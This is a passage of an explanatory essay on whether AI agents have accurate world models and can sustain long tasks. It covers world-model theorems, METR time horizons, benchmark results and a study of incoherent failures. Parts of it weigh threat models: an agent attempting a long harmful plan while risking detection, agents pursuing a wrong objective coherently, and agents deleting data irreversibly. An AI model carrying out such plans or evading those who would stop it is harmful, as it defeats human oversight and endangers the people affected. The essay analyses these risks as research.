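Depth can make up for unreliability. An agent with δ = 0.9 need only do a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but if it does so up to depth 801, it has to meet the same limits on error, because 800 × 0.1 is also 80. A system that usually fails at very long tasks may therefore still have a good world model, provided that its few successes are spread across enough different goals.

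### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent must restart the server ten times, with the server going down again after each success. Before it starts, it has to commit itself to one of two goals through its first action. It can aim for at most r successful restarts, or for more than r. If each restart works with probability 0.7, the chances are:

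| r | At most r successes | More than r successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible agent bets on "more than r" when r is 6 or lower and on "at most r" when r is 7 or higher. Somebody who knows nothing about the server can estimate the true probability by watching these choices. It must be between about 0.65 and 0.74, since any other value would make the agent switch bets at a different point. More restarts would narrow the range.

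An imperfect agent can pick the worse of two bets, but only when their chances of success are close enough. With δ = 0.2, it can do so only if the worse bet is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. No pair in the table is that close, so the agent still has to switch between 6 and 7. With δ = 0.5, it could choose either bet at both 6 and 7, so the observer would learn less.

Richens and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that needs only the agent's choices, not its internal calculations, so it applies equally to a neural network, a program written by hand and a person. A sceptic therefore cannot avoid the conclusion by saying that a network was trained only to imitate text.

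### Rare events and irreversible ones

For the event with a 1% probability, an error of 0.016 is larger than the probability. The theorem therefore allows an agent to treat the event as impossible and still do nearly as well as the best possible agent on all goals up to depth 101. At the same failure rate, the goals would have to reach a depth of about 250 before the limit ruled this out, and about 2,500 for an event with a probability of one in a thousand. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that agents with limited skill or a limited horizon need to learn only the more common transitions.

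Ignoring a rare failure is harmless when an agent is restarting a server. If one restart in a hundred fails for some unusual reason, an agent that never expected it can restart the server again. But suppose a clean-up command has a one-in-a-hundred chance of erasing the only copy of a customer database. An agent that runs the command a hundred times has a 63% chance of erasing the data at least once, and if it treats that outcome as impossible, it has no reason to make a copy first.

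The theorem does not strictly apply here because it assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state, which is false if data can be permanently lost. The proof also depends on returning to the same state repeatedly, which is impossible after an irreversible loss. The theorem therefore does not show that a competent agent has learned about such losses. Learning about them by experience is harmful, and it is also slow, since an agent would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once.

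A long harmful plan can fail even when each step is likely to succeed. If each of 200 steps carries a 1% chance that somebody notices and stops the agent, the agent has only about a 13% chance of completing the plan. An agent whose model of the world left out this risk would greatly overestimate its chances. It could still attempt the plan, and the first steps might do damage even if the rest failed.

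### Goals that need no model

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers "myopic" agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. It shows that even a perfect myopic agent's choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability.

A myopic agent only has to know which action is best, so it can do without knowing how likely each action is to work. For example, if restarting a server that is down is more likely to work than waiting, the agent should restart it, whether the chances of success are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

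Simple software has done much of its harm without any goal beyond the next step. Knight Capital's router, for example, only had to keep sending orders. Persistent attackers can also make a lot of progress one step at a time when they can see each success. When a person breaks a long plan into short instructions, the agent needs less of a model of the world because the person has supplied part of it.

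### A test with 20 states

Real agents may do well at most goals of a given depth and fail completely at others, in which case no useful failure rate holds for every goal. To test this case, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer records learned to reach deeper goals.

Every agent the researchers tested failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The researchers could still extract a fairly accurate world model from the agents' choices. As the agents managed deeper goals, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's limit on the error does. This is encouraging for applying the result to real systems, but the test environment had only 20 states, and an agent that manages a company's computers faces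 more than anyone could list.

The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. Richens and colleagues make no claim about either. Functional understanding, which also includes explaining, may require more.

Another gap concerns adaptation. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one. For instance, an agent that sees a warning light and an overheating machine together can predict both without knowing which causes the other. But it needs to know this to predict what will happen if somebody replaces the light. People trying to stop a harmful agent would constantly change its environment.

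For the argument about danger, the theorem's most important limit is that it concerns general competence. The proof uses a set of n goals to estimate a single transition probability on which they all depend. An agent that could carry out only one long plan need not have a complete model, just as someone can follow a recipe without knowing what would happen if they left out the eggs. Such an agent would struggle as soon as the plan went wrong. Whether a catastrophic plan could succeed without improvisation is an empirical question that we can't answer with a theorem about general agents.

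### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always sees the true state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but this involves a tradeoff.

Randomness weakens the result because an agent can do fairly well at two-way bets by tossing a coin. If it uses a fair coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r", it wins half the time on average, so it always does at least half as well as the best possible agent. Yet its choices carry no information about the probabilities. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and even then his limits are looser. At depth 101 with δ = 0.2, the error can reach about 0.13 for an event with a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.08 before, and about 0.05 for the event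 with a probability of 0.01.

The extension to hidden states is much weaker than it sounds. It seems to imply that even an agent that cannot see anything must know how its world works, but this follows only because the goals refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time. A blind agent can act at random until it happens to have restarted the server ten times, without ever noticing. The only choice it has to make intelligently is the first one, between the two bets, and to choose well it must already have the right probability from somewhere.

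Cifuentes's theorem does not hold if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. For example, if every state looks the same, the agent has nothing to get right or wrong. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slower success counted for less. Real agents see only part of their surroundings and have deadlines, so the theorem does not establish what they must know.

He did strengthen the original result in another way. Some goals in the first proof have an enormous number of alternatives, and he showed that goals with just two are enough. That makes the theorem more relevant to ordinary agents, which often choose between two courses of action.

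In both theorems, the agent is given its goal and the environment stays the same. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that face several environments without being told which one they are in. Such an agent can learn about its current environment only from its own past observations and actions, so anything it knows about that environment must be in its memory.

### How prediction errors add up

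The theorems show what an agent's success implies about its model. Engineers who build planning systems usually want to know how much a model's errors will reduce the agent's success. Their main tool is the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them for good outcomes.

Suppose a plan has H steps and can earn up to one point at each. At every step the model's predictions can be wrong by at most ε, meaning that the predicted and actual next states match with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The agent knows where it starts. After one step, the chance that the predicted path has left the real one is at most ε, after two steps at most 2ε, and so on. Adding these up gives a limit on the error in the forecast of the plan's total score:

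ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2.

Doubling the length of the plan therefore roughly quadruples the possible error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent result for plans with no fixed end, and notes that some researchers limit their systems to simulating fewer than ten steps ahead because the error grows this way.

The sum exaggerates the problem for very long plans, however, because a predicted path that has already left the real one cannot leave it again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original lemma is so loose that it becomes useless at settings researchers frequently use, and gives the tightest possible version. The difference is easy to see when the model is wrong about one prediction in a thousand. The table gives the largest possible error as a share of the maximum score:

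| Steps in the plan | Simple sum | Counting only the first departure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 500% | 90% |

Even by the more lenient calculation, a model that is right 99.9% of the time could be nearly worthless for predicting the outcome of a plan with 10,000 steps. This is the best mathematical support for the sceptics' argument. But it describes the worst case for an agent that writes its whole plan at the start, cares about every detail of every state and never checks the results, and few agents work that way.

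### What an agent can leave out

*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) uses a different form of the lemma, for plans of fixed length, which shows which errors matter. At each step, this form compares the average value of the next state under the real probabilities with its average value under the model's probabilities. The total error is at most the sum of these gaps. If the model predicts the wrong next state but that state is just as good for the goal as the real one, the mistake adds nothing to this sum.

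Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gets these values right, whatever else it gets wrong. A navigation app, for example, can ignore the colour of the buildings along a route. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same general point, that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose, as a weather model does with the atmosphere.

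A value-equivalent model only has to predict what affects the agent's own score, which greatly reduces how much the agent must understand to succeed. But the parts the model leaves out may matter a great deal to other people. For example, a machine that warms a river to get more electricity can forecast its score perfectly without predicting what happens to the fish. Such an agent can be very effective at its goal while ignorant of all the side effects, and making it better at the goal will not necessarily teach it about them.

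A value-equivalent model is also suited to one goal, or to a few similar ones. In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, an agent needs a full model only because it must succeed at so many different goals that nearly every detail matters to at least one of them. A narrow but dangerous agent could succeed with a much less complete model.

### Looking again after each step

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He thought that an agent that can keep looking at its surroundings does not need a detailed internal copy of them. For example, a driver who cannot predict the next hour's traffic can still arrive safely by watching the road and responding.

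Most current agents work this way. In the standard setup that Zhu describes, the agent takes an action, receives a new observation and adds it to its record of events before choosing again. If the agent in the table above checked the true state every ten steps, it would never have to forecast more than ten steps ahead, and the possible error would stay at 0.45% however long the task was.

An agent that can accurately predict ten steps ahead still needs some idea of whether the outcome is good in order to choose what to do. New observations also can't help if they arrive too late or leave out what matters. For example, an agent that deletes a backup may see nothing wrong until somebody needs the backup months later.

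Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks. The theorem lets the agent see the true state after every action, but the agent still needs a model because it must choose between the two bets before seeing any results. Observation can help an agent correct its course, but it comes too late for a choice the agent can't undo. How accurate a model a long plan needs therefore depends less on the number of steps than on how many are irreversible. Robbing a bank and cleaning a house might each take 200 steps, but the cleaner can redo nearly all of them, so cleaning needs a less accurate model.

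### Good directions from a bad map

Trained networks show what can happen when a system performs well without an accurate model of the world. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks of the type used in language models on routes through Manhattan. The training data did not include the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west", and the network learned to predict the next turn.

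One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes through a city. When researchers gave it new pairs of starting points and destinations, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The usual tests suggested that it had a very accurate model of the city, since nearly all its turns were legal and the researchers could usually identify its current intersection from its internal activity.

Vafa and colleagues distrusted these tests because a system can make legal moves without tracking its position. Their example is a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high. A program that drops discs at random, without using any information about the board, will almost always make a legal move because columns hardly ever fill up. So they tested whether the network treated two different routes to the same intersection as equivalent. If the destination is also the same, any continuation that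 is legal after one route is legal after the other. The network passed this test only 10% of the time.

The practical drawback became clear when the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that kept the destination within reach. They did the same with a second network, trained on 91 million random walks through the city. The table shows how often each network still produced a valid route.

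| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour into about a third of them. The first network failed on almost exactly that share, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin its route, although it had given excellent directions until then.

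The second network handled detours much better, but its map also seemed strange. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the streets implied by its routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether a few random slips could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

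### Losing one's place on a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They found a distinct internal code for nearly every intersection and could usually predict from the network's activity which intersection each street led to. For 99.6% of the intersections that came up in new routes, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy.

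They also showed that the network uses this map, a question the theorem by Richens and colleagues leaves open. In 200 test cases, they took a taxi one move from its destination and changed the network's internal code for the taxi's position to that of a different intersection, also one move from the destination. In 93% of cases, the network then made the move that would reach the destination from the false position. It never made that move without the change, and made it only 8% of the time when they inserted the code for a random intersection. A separate part of the network worked like a compass. When the researchers removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

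The illegal turns happened mostly because the network lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the code for another intersection can override it. This happened especially when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination, which hardly ever occurred in training. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after each move raised the share of routes with only legal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. Many of the position errors don't lead to illegal turns, because the network gives similar codes to intersections that allow the same turns.

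Vafa and colleagues seem to have been wrong about what was inside the random-walk network, but right that it was unreliable. Their conclusion holds up much better for the network that gave the best directions. In a network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy. That network could track direction but had a poor map, which was enough as long as nothing forced it off familiar routes.

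These small networks learned one city from scratch, while today's language models are trained on vastly more varied data. The comparison is still a reason not to judge agents by their success alone, because the network with the more impressive record had the worse model. Interfering with the network exposed this. The second network learned the map from random walks, which took it down many useless streets. An agent that has practised only successful plans may respond poorly when a plan fails.

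Losing one's place is also a different weakness from having no map, and probably easier to fix. A sceptic who sees an agent fail in the middle of a long task may conclude that it never understood the task. It may instead have understood and then lost track of what it had done. (How long current agents can work before this happens is a matter of measurement.)

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

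ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the best recent test of whether AI systems can build a world model for themselves. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Because memorised solutions should be of little use, a high score is evidence that an agent functionally understands the games.

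On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got very different scores on the same non-public set of games depending on its harness, the software that passes each new observation to the model and carries information from one turn to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

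The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so its score is the one to use for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's Standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what people can get from Astra when they give it a good memory, so it is the relevant score for judging danger.

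Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Earlier results were similar. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first with the official harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, says that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

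These gains resemble what happened when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the taxi network's sense of position. Both systems did much better once they could keep track of where they were, so their earlier failures had made their grasp of the rules look worse than it was. The gains also show how quickly a limit on planning can disappear, since going from 62.7% to 99.9% didn't require training a new model.

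ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. An agent that tried moves until something worked would presumably need many more, so this efficiency is better evidence of a world model than the score alone.

This makes it hard to maintain that current systems have no functional understanding or can only repeat plans they have seen, but it does not show that their models are accurate enough for long plans outside games. A puzzle's rules have to be simple enough for a newcomer to work out by playing, and a mistake has no consequences outside the game. A company or a power grid has rules that an agent would encounter once in a thousand actions, and breaking some of them could do irreversible damage. An agent could therefore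 score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and still treat a 1% chance of disaster as zero.

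## How long can today's agents keep a task on course?

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do before it goes wrong is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR introduced in 2025. A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster.

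### Turning task scores into hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score each of them automatically. METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent six times on every task, looks for runs in which the agent cheated, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

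S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, at the point where S(t) is 0.8.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. On METR tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who knows what they have already tried.

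### From 30 seconds to at least 16 hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for the 50% horizon up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last row is METR's estimate from May 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
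| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours |

The last two figures are much less certain than the others. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long they take people instead of timing anyone. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

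Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

METR published a harder set of tests in November 2026 and reported on them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also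 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can run tests on its code and correct itself as it goes, but it has no such test for whether a research idea is worth a month's work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents succeed at the kind of research its own staff do. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but the October rates still put the 50% horizon at no more than a few hours, well below METR's 16 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures like these that METR's chart badly misleads people about current capabilities.

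Some of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times people who are new to the task and have little context, so it thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. An hour of work by an OpenAI employee who knows the code could therefore correspond to several hours on METR's scale. The rest of the gap is probably because real work is messier than the test tasks, so the lower figure is the better guide for anyone planning to rely on an agent.

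### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing during each minute of work, counted in the time a person would take. If so, its chance of success falls with task length the way a radioactive substance decays over time. The half-life is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

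If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2<sup>−t/T</sup>.

Setting the success probability to 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32T, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Such a curve can arise when a task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The curve roughly fits METR's data, which Ord took as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes, since an agent that notices and retries failed steps can complete a much longer chain of subtasks.

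People did better on long tasks than Ord's model predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. The model then implies a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord thought this might be because people are better at repairing earlier failures, but he also pointed out that a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern.

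The assumption of a constant chance of failure worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The assumption failed badly for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. With a constant chance of failure, Opus 4.5 would have succeeded on 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than 80%.

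### Why the 80% horizon was so short

Chance may explain part of the discrepancy. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) said that the true 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, so one or two extra successes could change the estimate a lot. Both horizons also come from the same curve, so a few lucky successes on long tasks can raise the 50% horizon and flatten the curve even if the agent is no better at short tasks.

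The more interesting explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on 70% of tasks and only 20 minutes on the rest, perhaps because those involve a tool it uses badly. On tasks that take 27 minutes, it succeeds at 97% of the first kind and 39% of the second, which averages to 80%. On tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, it succeeds at 72% of the first kind and almost none of the second, which averages to 50%. These averages match the two figures METR reported for Opus 4.5, even though the imaginary agent's chance of failing stays constant throughout each task.

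Ord had allowed for this in a footnote to his original paper, and METR's data support it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026) found that an agent's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if chance alone decided the outcome of each run among tasks of similar difficulty. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) calculated that allowing for these differences between tasks changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

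In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of tasks twice as long. If the chance of failure stayed constant throughout a task, doubling its length would square the success rate, so they should have managed only about 21% of the longer tasks. Their success rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

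Ord, however, changed his mind in a different direction. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton which suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has already worked. Hamilton used a curve with one extra number, k:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)<sup>k</sup>),

where s sets the time scale. A k of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a k below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. But with k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, still well above 27, and Ord wrote that he was "pretty puzzled" by the gap.

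The risk of failure may not actually fall within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves cannot show that it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. In the example above, the agent's average risk falls as tasks get longer only because it fails nearly all the hard tasks early on.

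Repeated runs can distinguish between the two explanations. Two runs of a one-hour task expose an agent to two hours of risk. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, the agent should succeed on both runs as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at both lengths. It should succeed on both less often if the risk falls as a task goes on, and more often if the risk rises. When Zhao applied this test to the five leading models in METR's original data, including Opus 4.5, they succeeded on both runs more often than they would have if the risk were constant.

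This counts against the idea that the agents become more reliable as they work, but it is weaker evidence that they get worse. The tasks' difficulty for an AI may increase faster than the time they take a person. In METR's newer data, the result held for only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test most carefully, and it disappeared for all of them when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. He concludes that researchers need to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

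### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made tasks longer without making them harder. They gave models the complete plan and all the knowledge needed to carry it out, so any failure would be one of execution rather than reasoning.

Execution matters because small gains in accuracy have large effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. A test of short questions would hardly distinguish these accuracy levels, so progress that looks slow on such tests can let an agent complete much longer tasks.

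Sinha and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to make a mistake when the text it is given contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. The difficulty of handling long texts does not fully explain this effect, which also appeared in larger models. One plausible reason is that models are trained to continue text, so they tend to follow errors with more errors. If so, a single mistake can raise the risk for the rest of the task, which is one way the risk could rise as Zhao's first result suggests.

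But letting the models reason before each answer reduced self-conditioning and allowed them to carry out much longer tasks in one turn. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had seen a related improvement in records of failed runs. Newer agents were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while GPT-4 had often repeated the action that failed. The newer agents still had trouble when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

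### Running a shop for a year

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests the same weakness over a much longer period by having language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each part of the job was very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Someone who saw only a day's work would have overestimated how well the agents could run the business. Backlund and Petersson add that the job involves acquiring capital and managing resources, skills that a dangerous agent would also need.

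Running a business is a good test of coherence because decisions about stock and money have effects long after the agent makes them. An agent that forgets it has placed an order will buy the same goods twice and may run short of cash weeks later. *AutoVend* (2026) describes later tests that are more demanding. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, a version called Arena has several agents compete with one machine each, and other researchers have built a simulated supermarket and groups of online shops. *AutoVend* also points out that the final result alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A shop can lose money because the agent lost track of what it was doing or because it consistently followed a bad pricing policy.

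### Consistent errors and random ones

That distinction is the subject of a study by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

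Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, as when it always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when every failure is the same and approaches 1 when the failures are scattered.

For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a test in a fraction q of runs, the error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)<sup>2</sup> and the variance is q(1 − q). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals q. It measures how much of the error comes from variance, not how often the model fails, so a model that fails the test every time has an incoherence of 0, while a far more dependable model that fails once in a hundred runs has an incoherence of 0.99.

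Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. On all of these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their failures varied from run to run.

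Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might have caused the incoherence. To check, the researchers compared runs of the same task. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. But when the researchers told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Models may therefore reason for longer partly because they are already lost.

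The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed about as scattered or became more so on the hardest ones, though the researchers call that last trend noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

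Averaging several answers to the same question reduces the random part of the error, its variance. If bias and variance contribute equally to the error, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to a ninth and the incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 50% to 10%. In tests, variance fell at this rate with up to 32 answers from o4-mini. An agent acting in the world usually can't do the same, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

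Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This partly supports sceptics who doubt that AI systems can stick to a catastrophic plan. But a larger model whose rare failures are random may still succeed far more often than a smaller one, including at harmful tasks. A model may also fail consistently without having a hidden goal, giving the same wrong answer every time because it lacks a fact.

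The tasks also had correct answers, which the researchers think the models' training had mostly encouraged them to find. They acknowledge that if developers train a system towards the wrong objective, greater capability could remove its random errors and leave the consistent error of pursuing that objective, so the system would look more coherent as it improved. The commercial models they tested date from 2025 and had much shorter horizons than the agents of late 2026.

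### Where mistakes are cheap and nobody resists

Agents can now often finish well-defined software tasks that would take an expert a day or two, so it is no longer plausible that they inevitably go off course after a few steps. But METR's test tasks are more forgiving than real work. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about the risks people use it to illustrate, and *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized a single mistake. Results also vary with the type of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

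An opponent would make a larger difference than any of these. METR averages an agent's success over a fixed set of tasks, but someone trying to stop an agent can look for the situations it handles worst, as the researchers who beat KataGo did. An agent with a very long horizon on METR's tasks could still fail quickly against people who had found a weakness like this.

When errors are irreversible, a 50% or even an 80% success rate is far too low. An agent that must get 20 irreversible steps right needs a success rate of about 97% on each step to have an even chance of completing them all. At 80% per step, it would succeed about once in 87 attempts. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, all of them very short. Ord notes that two curves that fit the existing data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

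## How do AI agents cause damage by misreading their situation?

An agent that fails one of METR's test tasks usually wastes only computing time, but the same kind of mistake on a company's live systems can delete the customer database. This can happen without an attacker or a bad goal. In many documented cases, the agent was doing an assigned job and got a basic fact wrong: which system it was changing, whether an earlier step had worked, what its access entitled it to do, or what the user wanted.

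### Four facts an agent can get wrong

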